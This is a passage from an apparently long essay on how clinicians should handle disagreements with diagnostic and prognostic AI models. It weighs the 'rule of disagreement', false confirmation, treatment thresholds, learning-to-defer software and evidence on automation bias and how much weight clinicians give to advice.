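This objection is narrower than it may seem, because few people who want a human to have the final say also think the human should usually reject the model's advice. A clinician can have the right to decide and still nearly always defer, just as a judge who may reject an expert's testimony normally accepts it. Some accounts of human control do include a criterion for overriding the model. Under one that Pozzi and colleagues discuss in a footnote, humans should override a system whose output fails to reflect the moral reasons of the people it affects, for example because it conflicts with their values. That criterion covers a patient who would refuse the recommended treatment, but it doesn't help settle a dispute over whether his chance of recovery is 15% or 50%.

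Overruling the model can also burden the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the warning could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon argues that putting a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. Overruling a model well also depends on the clinician's skill. Professional guidance summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service, treats the loss of that skill as an ethical problem, because patients suffer when an automated system errs and the physician can no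 longer recognise the error.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, respond to a proposal that AI systems should supply second opinions in diagnosis. Whether a patient, a physician or an institution asks for the second opinion, they hold, the colleague should take as much care as if the first diagnosis were theirs to make, and shares responsibility for the result. They argue that software can't take the colleague's place:

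1. A physician who disagrees with an equally qualified colleague must justify the final diagnosis.
2. Colleagues can settle the matter by exchanging reasons, until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence.
3. A diagnostic system gives no reasons, does not respond to them, and cannot bear responsibility.
4. Therefore, if the system contradicts the physician, the case needs another physician.

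Under their rule of disagreement, such a contradiction "shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". If the system's output matches the physician's judgment, the physician may proceed. The rule is stricter than the similar advice of Beil and colleagues, and it comes with an argument for why the additional opinion must be human.

Kempt and Nagel anticipate the reply that physicians can now look inside many systems. LIME, for example, estimates which features of a case most influenced an output. They argue that the physician still has to interpret the result using their own assumptions, so it can serve as additional evidence but not as an independent check. They also argue against adjusting the software's settings until the output looks sensible, since that would only return the physician's own opinion.

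Another reply is that a system with proven accuracy should have the same standing as a colleague, even if it gives no reasons. Kempt and Nagel answer that its accuracy is a practical reason to believe it, but that without an explanation for the particular case the disagreement "is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". In their analogy, a physician consults a colleague with an excellent record, who gives a different diagnosis and then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think we would not allow the physician simply to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

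Kempt and Nagel's analogy with a colleague who has died does not show that a third person is necessary, though one might help. A sensible physician would surely go back to the scan and look for what the colleague had seen. If the physician then found the diagnosis convincing, they could adopt it and take full responsibility. Kempt and Nagel themselves observe that legal responsibility usually stays with the physician in charge, even after a human second opinion.

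The claim that machines cannot exchange reasons is also weaker than it was in 2021, when Kempt and Nagel wrote about systems that detect patterns in data. A physician can now ask a language model to explain why its output conflicts with a diagnosis, object to the explanation and get a revised one. That looks like an exchange of reasons, although the explanation may not describe what produced the original output. Pozzi and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations can give users a false sense of justification. If such exchanges become good enough, the case for a human colleague will rest mainly on responsibility. For now, many prognostic models, including that of Bamodu and colleagues, produce a probability and can't respond to questions about it.

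In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a shorter piece for a journal's blog, Kempt and Nagel (2021) also worry that physicians will misuse the machine by consulting it first and then working backwards to a diagnosis that matches. The physician and the machine would then never disagree, so no colleague would be called. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has entered a diagnosis, together with an appeal to professional ethics. The software seems more dependable than the appeal. They exempt places without enough doctors, where a machine's diagnosis may be better than none.

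### Why agreement is not proof

The rule requires no further check when the physician and the system agree. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justification too. Two physicians can reach the same conclusion by coincidence or for incompatible reasons, and they find this out only by comparing their reasons. A physician who can't examine the system's reasons can't know whether its output confirms their own conclusion. Jongsma and Sand conclude that consistency would require a second physician in every case. The system would then slow diagnosis instead of saving time, which they count as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

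Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025), as cited by Pozzi and colleagues, use the term "false confirmation" for cases in which the clinician and the AI agree and both are wrong. Such agreement is dangerous because it strengthens a mistaken belief and removes the motive to look again. How common it is depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the model is right for 90 and the physician for 85. If the physician's mistakes include all of the model's, they agree wrongly on 10 patients and disagree on five. Under the rule, only those five would get a second opinion. If the two never make the same mistake, there are no false confirmations.

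The figures from City of Hope suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. By the rough reconstruction given earlier, more than half of all deaths within three months occurred among patients whom neither the oncologist nor the model had expected to die. These deaths don't necessarily mean that both were wrong, however. About 10% of that group died, and a physician who had put each patient's risk at 10% would have made no mistake about any of them. In prognosis, a single unexpected death is not enough to show false confirmation, which can be seen only in a group of patients who die clearly more often than both the clinicians and the model estimated.

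Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can mislead, but their conclusion does not follow. Agreement and disagreement may both need justification, but not necessarily in the same amount. If the physician and the model work independently and each is usually right, their agreement makes an error less likely, whereas their disagreement on a yes-or-no question means that one of them is wrong. It is therefore reasonable to spend a colleague's scarce time on the disagreements. A physician who reached a diagnosis before seeing the model's output already has reasons for it, and needs only a general reason to treat the model as a check. The model's record on similar patients could provide that reason for many cases at once.

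This defence is weakest in assuming that the physician and the model judge independently. They do not if the physician saw the output first, or if both learned from the same distorted history, as they may have where hospitals withdraw treatment early. Where they do, their agreement on a poor prognosis after a cardiac arrest may only reflect that practice. Jongsma and Sand regard the problem as smaller in visual diagnosis of skin cancer, where the features a system uses are closely related to the disease, than in applications where that relation is less certain. Prognosis seems to be one of the less certain applications. Jongsma and Sand suggest training physicians to watch for declining accuracy and poor data, which would help catch some false confirmations that would not trigger a rule based on disagreement.

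### Do colleagues really exchange reasons?

The rule also assumes that medical colleagues explain their views, listen and change their minds, which they don't always do. A neurologist may write "agree, poor outlook" in the notes and move on. They may be relying on a trained sense that something is wrong, which is hard to put into words. Pozzi and colleagues value this tacit knowledge and treat it as a reason not to defer to the model, but it also weakens the argument that human colleagues are preferable because they give reasons.

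Kempt and Nagel admit that physicians' requests for second opinions are mostly informal and often hard to distinguish from casual consultations. Similarly, in interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a study of clinicians who look for melanoma, some very experienced clinicians compared using AI to asking a colleague. They consulted it in the few cases where they were still unsure, but differed on whether it was like an expert, an equal or a less able colleague. They seem to have wanted another opinion to compare with their own, and they could use it without a discussion.

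A rival view, which Kempt and Nagel attribute to Braun and colleagues, fits this behaviour better. It holds that because most diagnoses are uncertain, a conflicting output is one more piece of evidence for the physician to weigh, not a dispute to resolve. Kempt and Nagel reply that a human second opinion would then also be just one more piece of evidence, whereas both theory and practice treat it as the judgement of an equal.

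They can also say that their claim is about what a second opinion should be. That is a fair defence of the ideal, but it means that another physician's signature alone does not provide the benefit that justifies the rule. The colleague has to examine the case, give reasons and be willing to hear the other side, and a hospital that adopts the rule would have to make time for this.

### When a disagreement is meaningful

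Kempt and colleagues first ask why the physician and the system conflict, calling a physician's error a mistake and a system's error a malfunction. In one of their breast cancer examples, the physician miscopies the patient's treatment history and plans a first treatment, while the system correctly refers to the previous ones. In another, the system misreads the images and reports very late-stage cancer in a woman with no symptoms. Neither conflict needs much debate, because once someone finds the error, the other conclusion stands.

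With another patient, the physician finds no cancer and the system reports an early stage of it. No one has found an error, and the physician understands how the system might have reached its result well enough to see it as an assessment of evidence. Kempt and colleagues call this a meaningful disagreement. Without that understanding, the conflict would not qualify, because it would be like being contradicted by a parrot, which repeats what it has learned without meaning anything by it.

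In a meaningful disagreement, they give the physician the power to break the tie and a "prerogative to be wrong". But they also require the physician to have reasons for rejecting the system's suggestion, a condition the overruling policy lacked. They argue that rejecting it without reasons is as bad as ignoring a colleague's second opinion, even if the physician is willing to take full responsibility.

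The account of meaningful disagreement seems to conflict with the rule of disagreement, although Kempt and Nagel co-wrote the papers on both. The rule requires the physician to consult a colleague, while the account lets the physician decide alone after giving reasons. The two are compatible if the colleague's task is to hear and test those reasons while the physician in charge still decides, but neither paper spells this out.

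The account also has a practical gap, because a physician who misses an error will treat the resulting disagreement as meaningful. In the invented case, the nurse's score of "none" for a patient on a muscle-blocking drug would look like ordinary evidence to anyone who did not check the drug chart. So someone has to check for errors before treating a disagreement as meaningful.

### A small clot and three possible treatments

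Pozzi and colleagues test all three policies on an invented patient. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the stomach or bowel. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries.

Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients. Physicians usually give anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing and new ones from forming, but these can cause serious bleeding. Small clots like this one may not always need treatment, especially in a patient who bleeds easily, and clinical guidelines leave the choice open.

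A hypothetical system called PE-TER has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians. It recommends a full dose of anticoagulants for a stable patient who is afraid of them after bad experiences. Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

If Dr. Parker defers to the system, she gives the patient the full dose of anticoagulants and disregards what she has seen and heard at the bedside. She may ignore a sound warning about the clot if she overrules it. Pozzi and colleagues prefer a third option. The recommendation might prompt her to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose.

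This is plausible, but falling between the other two options doesn't make a short course right. It could expose the patient to bleeding without protecting well enough against the clot. Dr. Parker needs evidence that it suits this patient, just as she would for either of the other options. Likewise, nobody should settle on 32.5% for the man in the coma merely because it is halfway between 15% and 50%.

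Pozzi et al. argue against asking a colleague because treatment for an embolism must be prompt and delay could harm the patient. They add that the colleague might propose yet another treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and leave Dr. Parker with three recommendations instead of two. The objection about delay would be strong if the patient were collapsing, but it is weak here because the patient is stable and the physician already proposes to wait and watch. A telephone call would take a few minutes. The colleague might indeed propose a third treatment, but that proposal can also reveal that the first two rested on a shaky assumption.

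### Can a protocol sort disagreements first?

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that it is "not desirable to have a standard protocol" for all disagreements. They think the three policies share the bad assumptions that every disagreement needs resolving, that whoever has more authority should settle it, that agreement is harmless, and that clinician and system are opponents. They use "authority" in a strong sense, where an authority's view is a reason to disregard one's other evidence, and they think neither a model nor a physician should be treated that way in most medical decisions. They also think disagreement can be useful, because it exposes uncertainty and makes people more careful.

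Kempt and colleagues had already described conflict as an opportunity, quoting the philosopher John Dewey, who called it "the gadfly of thought". But a dispute may be instructive and still need a decision. Dr. Parker may remain uncertain about the embolism but must still decide tonight whether to give the patient an anticoagulant. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, which draws on a May 2025 discussion in Oxford, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open how to tell which disagreements need resolving and whether to inform the patient. A workable answer to the first question is that a disagreement needs resolving when the two views would lead to different treatment and the choice cannot wait.

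The variety of disagreements is a good reason to reject a protocol that prescribes the same response every time, but it doesn't rule out every standard procedure. A protocol could begin with identifying the kind of disagreement, just as emergency department protocols for chest pain begin with finding out which of its many causes is likely. Pozzi and colleagues come close to saying so themselves when they write that different sources of disagreement warrant different responses.

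Pozzi and colleagues' own case shows how such a protocol could work. Dr. Parker would first check for errors. The paper describes PE-TER as comparing the patient with people who are stable and healthy overall, an odd comparison for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If the system missed that history, its recommendation was meant for a different sort of patient, and Dr. Parker should enter the history and run the system again, which she can do without consulting a colleague.

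If PE-TER's input did include the history, she would ask what other information she has that the model lacked. Her impression that the patient is stable is evidence about the danger of waiting. The patient's fear of anticoagulants is partly evidence too, if the bad experience was a bleed. Otherwise it is a preference to discuss with the patient. If the remaining disagreement is over how to weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk from the clot, a colleague who treats many such patients could help.

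Pozzi and colleagues could reasonably reply that their case involves evidence, weighing and values all at once, so a protocol that required Dr. Parker to choose one label would mislead her. She also cannot always tell how the system weighed the evidence. The protocol should therefore be a series of checks, more than one of which may reveal a reason for the disagreement. Most can be done without seeing inside the model, since they require only its list of inputs, the patient's record and a conversation. If the other checks find nothing, the clinician would attribute the disagreement to a difference in weighing, which is an untidy but usable definition. In an emergency, there may be time only to search for errors.

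Researchers have sorted disagreements after the event, both over discharges (Wu and colleagues) and over treatment decisions (the breast cancer study described earlier). Sorting them at the bedside is harder, because the physician looking for a mistake may be the one who made it. That is one reason to involve a colleague in the sorting itself when the stakes are high.

After the checks, the physician of the man in the coma would do better to ask the neurologist how much the 35 minutes without circulation still matter, now that the man's pupils react and his EEG shows none of the worst patterns. Asking whether the 15% or the 50% estimate is right would encourage the neurologist to take sides.

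## When is another human opinion worth asking for?

Two estimates can be far apart and still lead to the same treatment. When they do, a physician has little reason to ask a colleague which one is right, so it helps to check first whether the choice of treatment depends on the answer.

### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient may have a deep infection. A model puts the probability at 30% and the physician puts it at 60%. Treatment will help if the infection is there and do harm if it is not. Let p be the probability of infection, B the benefit of treatment to an infected patient and H the harm to an uninfected one. Treating is better than not treating when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranging this gives the treatment threshold:

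p > H / (H + B)

The approach comes from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the treatment is an antibiotic that helps four times as much as it harms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Both estimates are above 20%, so the patient should get the antibiotic whether the model or the physician is right. If the treatment is a major operation with a benefit of 11 units and a harm of 9, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 11), or 45%. The physician's estimate is above 45% and the model's is below it, so someone has to resolve the disagreement.

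In a prognosis, p is the chance of recovery, and the threshold is the chance above which continuing treatment is better than stopping. If the man in the coma would have accepted weeks of intensive care for a 10% chance of a good recovery, both 15% and 50% favour continuing. If he would have wanted at least a 25% chance, only the 50% estimate does. The benefit and harm depend on what he values, so the physician may learn more from asking his wife about his wishes than from asking a neurologist for a third estimate.

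### What a further opinion is worth

Another opinion is worth asking for when the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the gain if it does, outweighs the delay and the staff time it takes.

If the physician's 60% estimate in the operation example is well calibrated, 60 of 100 such patients have the infection and 40 do not. A colleague who is right about 80% of each group would advise against operating on 32 of the uninfected patients and, mistakenly, on 12 of the infected ones. Following this advice changes the plan for 44 patients. Of these, 32 avoid a harm of 9 units each (288 in total), and 12 lose a benefit of 11 units each (132 in total). The net gain is 156 units, or about 3.5 per changed decision and 1.6 per patient. The physician should therefore ask if waiting for the colleague would harm the patient by half a unit, but operate without asking if it would harm the patient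 by two units.

The same colleague's opinion doesn't change the decision about the antibiotic. If the colleague finds no infection, the probability of infection falls from 60% to 27% (12 of 44). That is still above 20%, so the patient gets the antibiotic anyway.

But if the physician had started from the model's 30%, the colleague's "no" would have lowered the probability to about 10%, and the antibiotic would no longer have been justified. A further opinion can therefore be useful even when the physician's and the model's estimates support the same treatment, provided the starting estimate is close enough to the threshold. Pauker and Kassirer described two further thresholds for deciding when to use a diagnostic test. The physician should withhold treatment without more tests below the "testing" threshold, and treat without more tests above the "test-treatment" threshold. If the colleague's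 opinion counts as a test and has no downside, these thresholds are about 6% and 50% for the antibiotic, and any downside narrows the range between them.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved a general version of this result and checked the proof by computer. Before the physician hears a colleague's opinion, the expected change in the physician's probability is zero. Keeping the original plan is therefore worth the same on average with or without the opinion, and any gain comes from cases in which the plan changes. A colleague can have a lot of information that the model lacks and still not affect the decision.

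Shah and colleagues estimated how often a radiologist's answer has no decision value, using a chest X-ray model and five radiologists who had read 500 images for five conditions. For each radiologist, they looked at the tenth of cases where the radiologist's answer differed most from the model's estimate. The answer had no decision value in 11.2% of these cases with a threshold of 50%, but in 97.4% with a threshold of 83%, because the model rarely gave a probability close enough to 83% for one reading to matter. They had no independent record of who was ill and used the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. This affects how well the exact percentages would transfer to another hospital, but it hardly weakens the contrast between them, since the images and readers were the same at both thresholds.

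A hospital also needs to know how often a colleague would change the plan. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for second opinions from language models, summarises reviews of cancer care which found that team discussion often changes a patient's management, though the effect varies with who attends and how complete the information is. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 280 referred patients in which the final diagnosis exactly matched the referring one in only 12% of cases and differed significantly in 21%. Diagnoses probably change less often in routine cases, since these patients had all been referred.

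A second opinion that changes the plan also does not always improve it. Raghu and colleagues cite a source on tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. Some of a colleague's apparent insight may therefore be ordinary variation, which would make the plan worse about as often as better.

### Signs that a case needs a colleague

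Nobody will do this arithmetic at the bedside, but it suggests when to ask for another opinion. The clearest reason is that the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold. The next is that one of the possible actions is irreversible. A physician who continues treatment today can still stop it tomorrow, but usually can't correct a mistaken decision to withdraw a ventilator. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), a legal analysis, includes a proposal to send high-stakes conflicts to human review automatically, particularly when the system reports low confidence or high risk. Berz also warns that such review uses scarce resources and can introduce the second physician's own subjectivity.

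A model's low confidence is an imperfect guide to which cases need a second opinion. A model is most uncertain about a yes-or-no outcome when it estimates a 50% chance. But if the treatment threshold is 10%, a small change in the estimate could change the decision for a patient at 12%. A hospital that sends only the 50% cases for review would miss that patient.

Time matters too. For the man in the coma, the cost of asking is perhaps a day of intensive care that turns out to be futile, whereas in an emergency the same delay could be fatal. (When the passage of time is likely to be more informative than another opinion, staff can also agree to a time-limited trial of treatment.)

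The physician should also consider whether the patient resembles those in the model's training data. Berz suggests that the screen could show this next to the probability. If the patient is very different, the model's agreement or disagreement is weak evidence about whether the physician is right. The physician then can't rely on the model as a check, which in a serious case is a reason to ask a colleague.

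If the model's input is incomplete or wrong, staff should correct it and run the model again before asking a colleague for a second opinion. Otherwise the colleague may spend time on a disagreement that the correction would have resolved.

Pozzi and Jongsma mention that a decision about admission to intensive care may also depend on the number of free beds, the patient's expectations and hospital protocols. A second opinion on the prognosis won't help when the obstacle is one of these other factors, such as a lack of beds.

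### The rule of disagreement on 1,000 patients

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a second physician is required only when the first physician and the system contradict each other. To test this with arithmetic, suppose a clinician and a model each make a yes-or-no judgement about 1,000 patients. The clinician is wrong about 200 and the model about 150. A reviewer decides every case on which they disagree and is right 80% of the time.

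If the errors are independent, the clinician and the model are both wrong about 30 patients (20% of 150). Only the clinician is wrong about another 170 and only the model about another 120, so the reviewer sees 290 cases and gets 58 of them wrong. Adding the 30 shared errors, which nobody reviews, gives 88 errors in total, far fewer than the clinician's 200 or the model's 150.

Now suppose the clinician and the model share 100 errors, perhaps because the same scans mislead both. The clinician alone is wrong about another 100 patients and the model alone about another 50, so the reviewer sees only the 150 cases where they disagree and gets 30 wrong. With the 100 shared errors, the total is 130, although the clinician, the model and the reviewer are each as accurate as before.

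| Errors shared by clinician and model | Cases sent for review | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 70 |
| 30 (independent errors) | 290 | 88 |
| 100 | 150 | 130 |
| 150 (all of the model's errors) | 50 | 160 |

Correlated errors therefore limit what the rule can achieve. They also lead to fewer reviews, so a hospital that counted only its disputes could wrongly conclude that it was improving. In the last row, the rule does worse than following the model, because the model is right in all 50 disputes and the reviewer overturns it in 10 of them.

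Asking a reviewer is better than following the model only if the reviewer is right in more of the disputed cases. With independent errors, the model is right in 170 of the 290 disputes, so the reviewer would have to be right more than 59% of the time. With 100 shared errors, that threshold rises to 67%, which is about the share of disputes in which the model was right at City of Hope. Disputed cases tend to be hard, so a tired colleague with five minutes to spare might not be right that often.

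There is some evidence that humans and AI systems often make different mistakes. Berz describes a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone because their errors complemented one another. That advantage depends on the humans and AI systems judging cases separately. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. On a set of questions where about 89% of the model's predictions were wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time after seeing the predictions. So on roughly 12 in every 100 of these questions, seeing the prediction seems to have led clinicians to share the model's error, when disagreement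 would have triggered a review.

### Checking some of the agreements

Sending every case to a second physician, even when the clinician and the model agree, could make decisions worse, though Jongsma and Sand think consistency would require it. If the clinician and the model make independent errors, they agree on 710 patients and are wrong about 30 of them. If the second physician made the final decision on all 710 and were right 80% of the time, there would be 142 errors instead of 30. A second physician who disagrees with both the clinician and the model should therefore reopen the case rather than decide it.

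A hospital can instead review a sample of agreements, mainly to find out how many errors the clinicians and the model share. In the 1,000-patient example, about 4% of agreements are wrong when errors are independent, and about 12% when 100 errors are shared. From the error rate in the sample, the hospital can tell whether its rule leaves 88 errors or 130, which it cannot learn from the disputes alone.

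One ordinary reviewer isn't accurate enough to distinguish the two situations easily. A reviewer with 80% accuracy would object to about 23 of every 100 agreements in the first situation and 27 in the second, mostly by mistake. Agreements may be easier to judge than disputes, and a reviewer with 95% accuracy would object to about 9 and 16. Even then, the hospital would need a few hundred cases to tell the situations apart with much confidence. It would be better to ask a panel, or to wait for the patient's outcome where the treatment hasn't determined it.

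The hospital should also draw the sample itself, because clinicians are unlikely to volunteer these cases. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in complex treatment decisions, participants often became more confident when the information matched their existing plan. After a cardiac arrest, it would make sense to sample most heavily from cases where the physician and the model both expect a poor outcome, since early withdrawal of treatment may have biased both. A reviewer from the same hospital may share that bias, so an outside reviewer would be better.

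### Software that chooses cases for a second reading

Researchers have tried for years to automate the choice of which cases get a second opinion. Raghu and colleagues studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for damage caused by diabetes. Patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist, but doctors disagreed about whether the patient had reached grade 3 on more than 20% of the images. The researchers trained models to predict which images doctors would disagree about, so that a hospital could send those patients for a second opinion.

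Raghu and colleagues measured disagreement as the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image would differ. If three doctors choose grade 2 and one chooses grade 3, for example, that chance is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375. They proved that training a model to predict the grades, then using the spread of its probabilities to predict disagreement, tends to overestimate disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks. Two patients might have identical photographs but different medical histories, and every doctor might give the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 3. A model that sees only the photographs will divide its prediction between the two grades, although the doctors agree about each patient.

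Predicting disagreement directly avoids this bias. It did slightly better than the best version of the indirect method, with an AUROC of 78.1% against 76.6%. A second test used images that three specialists had discussed until they agreed on a grade. The task was to rank these images by how far individual doctors' grades differed from the agreed grade. The direct models did this about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades. That is useful, since five extra readings per patient would be too expensive. But the measure treats a split between grades 1 and 2 the same as one between grades 2 and 3, even though only the second affects whether the patient sees a specialist.

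Another approach is learning to defer, in which software learns whether to let the model decide each case or pass it to a human. *DeferredSeg* (2026), which applies this approach to outlining structures in medical images, traces it to work by Madras and colleagues. Unlike the rule of disagreement, learning to defer makes its choice before any human has looked at the case. This can reduce the number of cases humans have to read, but no human checks the cases left to the model.

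*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) examines a Vietnamese hospital that used an AI tool to read chest X-rays. The final reports for 9,775 patients differed from the tool's output in 6.5% of judgements, averaged across the possible findings. Radiologists could see the output while writing their reports, so the disagreement rate might have been higher if they had read the X-rays without it.

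Sanchez and colleagues designed a system that would predict when a radiologist would disagree with an AI tool and show the radiologist the urgent disagreements first. It would add findings to the report automatically where it expected agreement. If the radiologist still rejected a trustworthy AI prediction on an urgent finding, the system would request a second reading. The second reader would get a neutral question, such as whether the patient has a collapsed lung, without seeing the radiologist's conclusion or the AI's prediction.

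In a simulation, the radiologists' workload fell by 4.8% when 5% of disagreements on urgent findings went to a second reader, and rose by 6.67% when all of them did. Making radiologists check false alarms, where the system predicted a disagreement that did not exist, added more work than sending real disagreements to a colleague. The workload fell by about 10% when the system raised false alarms in 1% of the cases without disagreement, but rose by 12% when it did so in 10% of them.

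These figures are rough. A single radiologist had labelled more than 99% of the images, the researchers guessed the time required, and they used weighted coin flips in place of the models that would predict disagreement and identify which AI outputs to trust. The simulation does not show whether the second readings would have made any report more accurate.

Newer work has begun to use real human readings. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI alone was right in 92.0% of judgements, radiologists alone in 91.9%, and radiologists with AI in 92.3%. The classic method reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the software could also pass a case to a radiologist together with the AI's prediction, with 38.2%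 of cases going to a human.

That is a large improvement, but it may not require sophisticated software. Software given only the condition in question, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. It could only assign each of the 14 conditions to the AI, the radiologist or the two together, which a hospital could do with a printed list. Sun and colleagues also pooled the radiologists' answers and treated them as coming from a single reader, so an individual radiologist might not do as well.

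Shah and colleagues also found that a simple method, reviewing the X-rays whose predicted probability was closest to the threshold, was hard to beat. When the threshold was 50% and radiologists could review 10 of every 100 X-rays, this method added 7.4 correct decisions per 100 X-rays. Picking cases at random added 3.9, and a basic version of learning to defer added 2.9. The researchers' own method, which also estimates what the radiologist is likely to say, added 8.8. Even random review corrected many errors, so this model was often wrong, and a hospital with a better one should expect smaller gains. Sorting cases by their distance from the threshold needs no extra software, but it does need a well-calibrated model and a threshold that reflects what patients want.

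Simulations like these usually assume that a clinician who receives a case from the software will judge it as if there were no AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by replacing predictions that were likely to be wrong with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians who saw the message were 55% accurate, compared with 50% for those who saw the bad predictions and 62% for those working without AI, though the difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. But clinicians who saw the message failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The increase was only two percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, but that comparison was exploratory. The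 neutral question that Sanchez and colleagues proposed might avoid the problem, because the second reader would not know that a model had been involved.

Almost all of this research is about diagnosis from images. Similar software for prognosis would need independent estimates from several clinicians for each patient, which hospitals rarely collect. Elmer and colleagues collected such estimates for patients who died after a cardiac arrest, and the experts often disagreed. Software trained on those estimates might identify patients whose prognosis experts would disagree about, before anyone withdraws treatment.

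## How do clinicians and models change each other's answers?

Clinicians usually see the model's output before deciding, and a language model may receive the clinician's opinion along with the case, so each can change the other's answer. The calculations for the rule of disagreement assumed that both keep their initial answers. When either answer changes in this way, the number of recorded disagreements no longer shows how often the two would have differed working alone.

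### Two opposite errors

Clinicians show automation bias when they accept a machine's output despite contradictory evidence. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites aviation research in which automated guidance made people less likely to look for other information. It also cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

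Unwarranted dismissal, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a correct output without a good reason. In the invented case, the physician would show automation bias by lowering the estimate from 50% to 15% just because the screen shows 15%, despite the newer evidence from the bedside. If a well-calibrated model had also used that evidence, staying at 50% because the man "seems like a fighter" would be unwarranted dismissal.

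A warning that makes clinicians more sceptical of a model in general leads them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones. Suppose a model and a physician disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 60 of them. A physician who can't tell which 60, and who follows the model half the time, wrongly accepts 20 outputs and wrongly rejects 30. After a warning about AI errors, the physician follows the model only a quarter of the time. Wrong acceptances fall to 10, but wrong rejections rise to 45, so total errors increase from 50 to 55. To reduce both kinds of error, the physician has to get better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Accepting 45 of the 60 correct outputs and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, for example, would leave 25 errors.

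### How much weight clinicians give to advice

Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, measured how much advice changes clinicians' prognoses. The analysis included 283 of the 323 palliative care clinicians who enrolled: 138 doctors, 116 nurses and 29 others, such as physiotherapists and healthcare assistants. Nearly all of these 283 worked in the United Kingdom. Each clinician read five summaries based on real patients with advanced cancer. For each patient, they estimated the chance of surviving the next two weeks, received another estimate as advice, and then gave a final estimate.

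Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, read on the study website that the advice came from a prognostic algorithm called PiPS-B14. The other half read that it came from another clinician, who was a nurse if the participant was a doctor and a doctor otherwise. In fact, the algorithm produced all of the advice, and both groups received identical advice (50%, 75% or 90%, depending on the patient).

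The researchers then calculated the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a clinician moved:

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), clinicians averaged 0.44 when the advice was labelled as the algorithm's and 0.31 when it was labelled as a colleague's. At those averages, a clinician who starts at 60% and receives advice of 90% would move to about 73% with the algorithm label and about 69% with the colleague label.

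That difference is small for one patient, but it was consistent. Doctors and nurses both gave the algorithm about 0.13 more weight than they gave a colleague. The gap was only 0.03 among the other professions, but that group had 29 people, too few to show whether it really differed. Total years of experience made no clear difference. On average, clinicians gave less weight to advice of 75% (0.31) than to advice of 50% (0.40) or 90% (0.43).

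The result does not show that clinicians generally prefer machines to people. Bruun and colleagues told the algorithm group that the tool had predicted survival as accurately as a doctor or nurse, but told the other group nothing about the colleague's record. The colleague was also anonymous and always from a different profession. A neurologist the physician has trusted for ten years might have more influence than either the algorithm or an anonymous colleague.

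The trial measured influence, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the final estimates were better than the initial ones. If two estimates are independent and equally accurate, it is sensible to average them, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. By that rough benchmark, clinicians gave both kinds of advice too little weight, and the colleague's far too little.

With these weights, a model's estimate of 15% would lower the physician's estimate in the invented case from 50% to about 35%, while the same estimate from a colleague would lower it only to 39%. This is awkward for hospitals that rely on second opinions, because a colleague who checks the model may influence the physician less than the model already has.

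### When the advice is wrong

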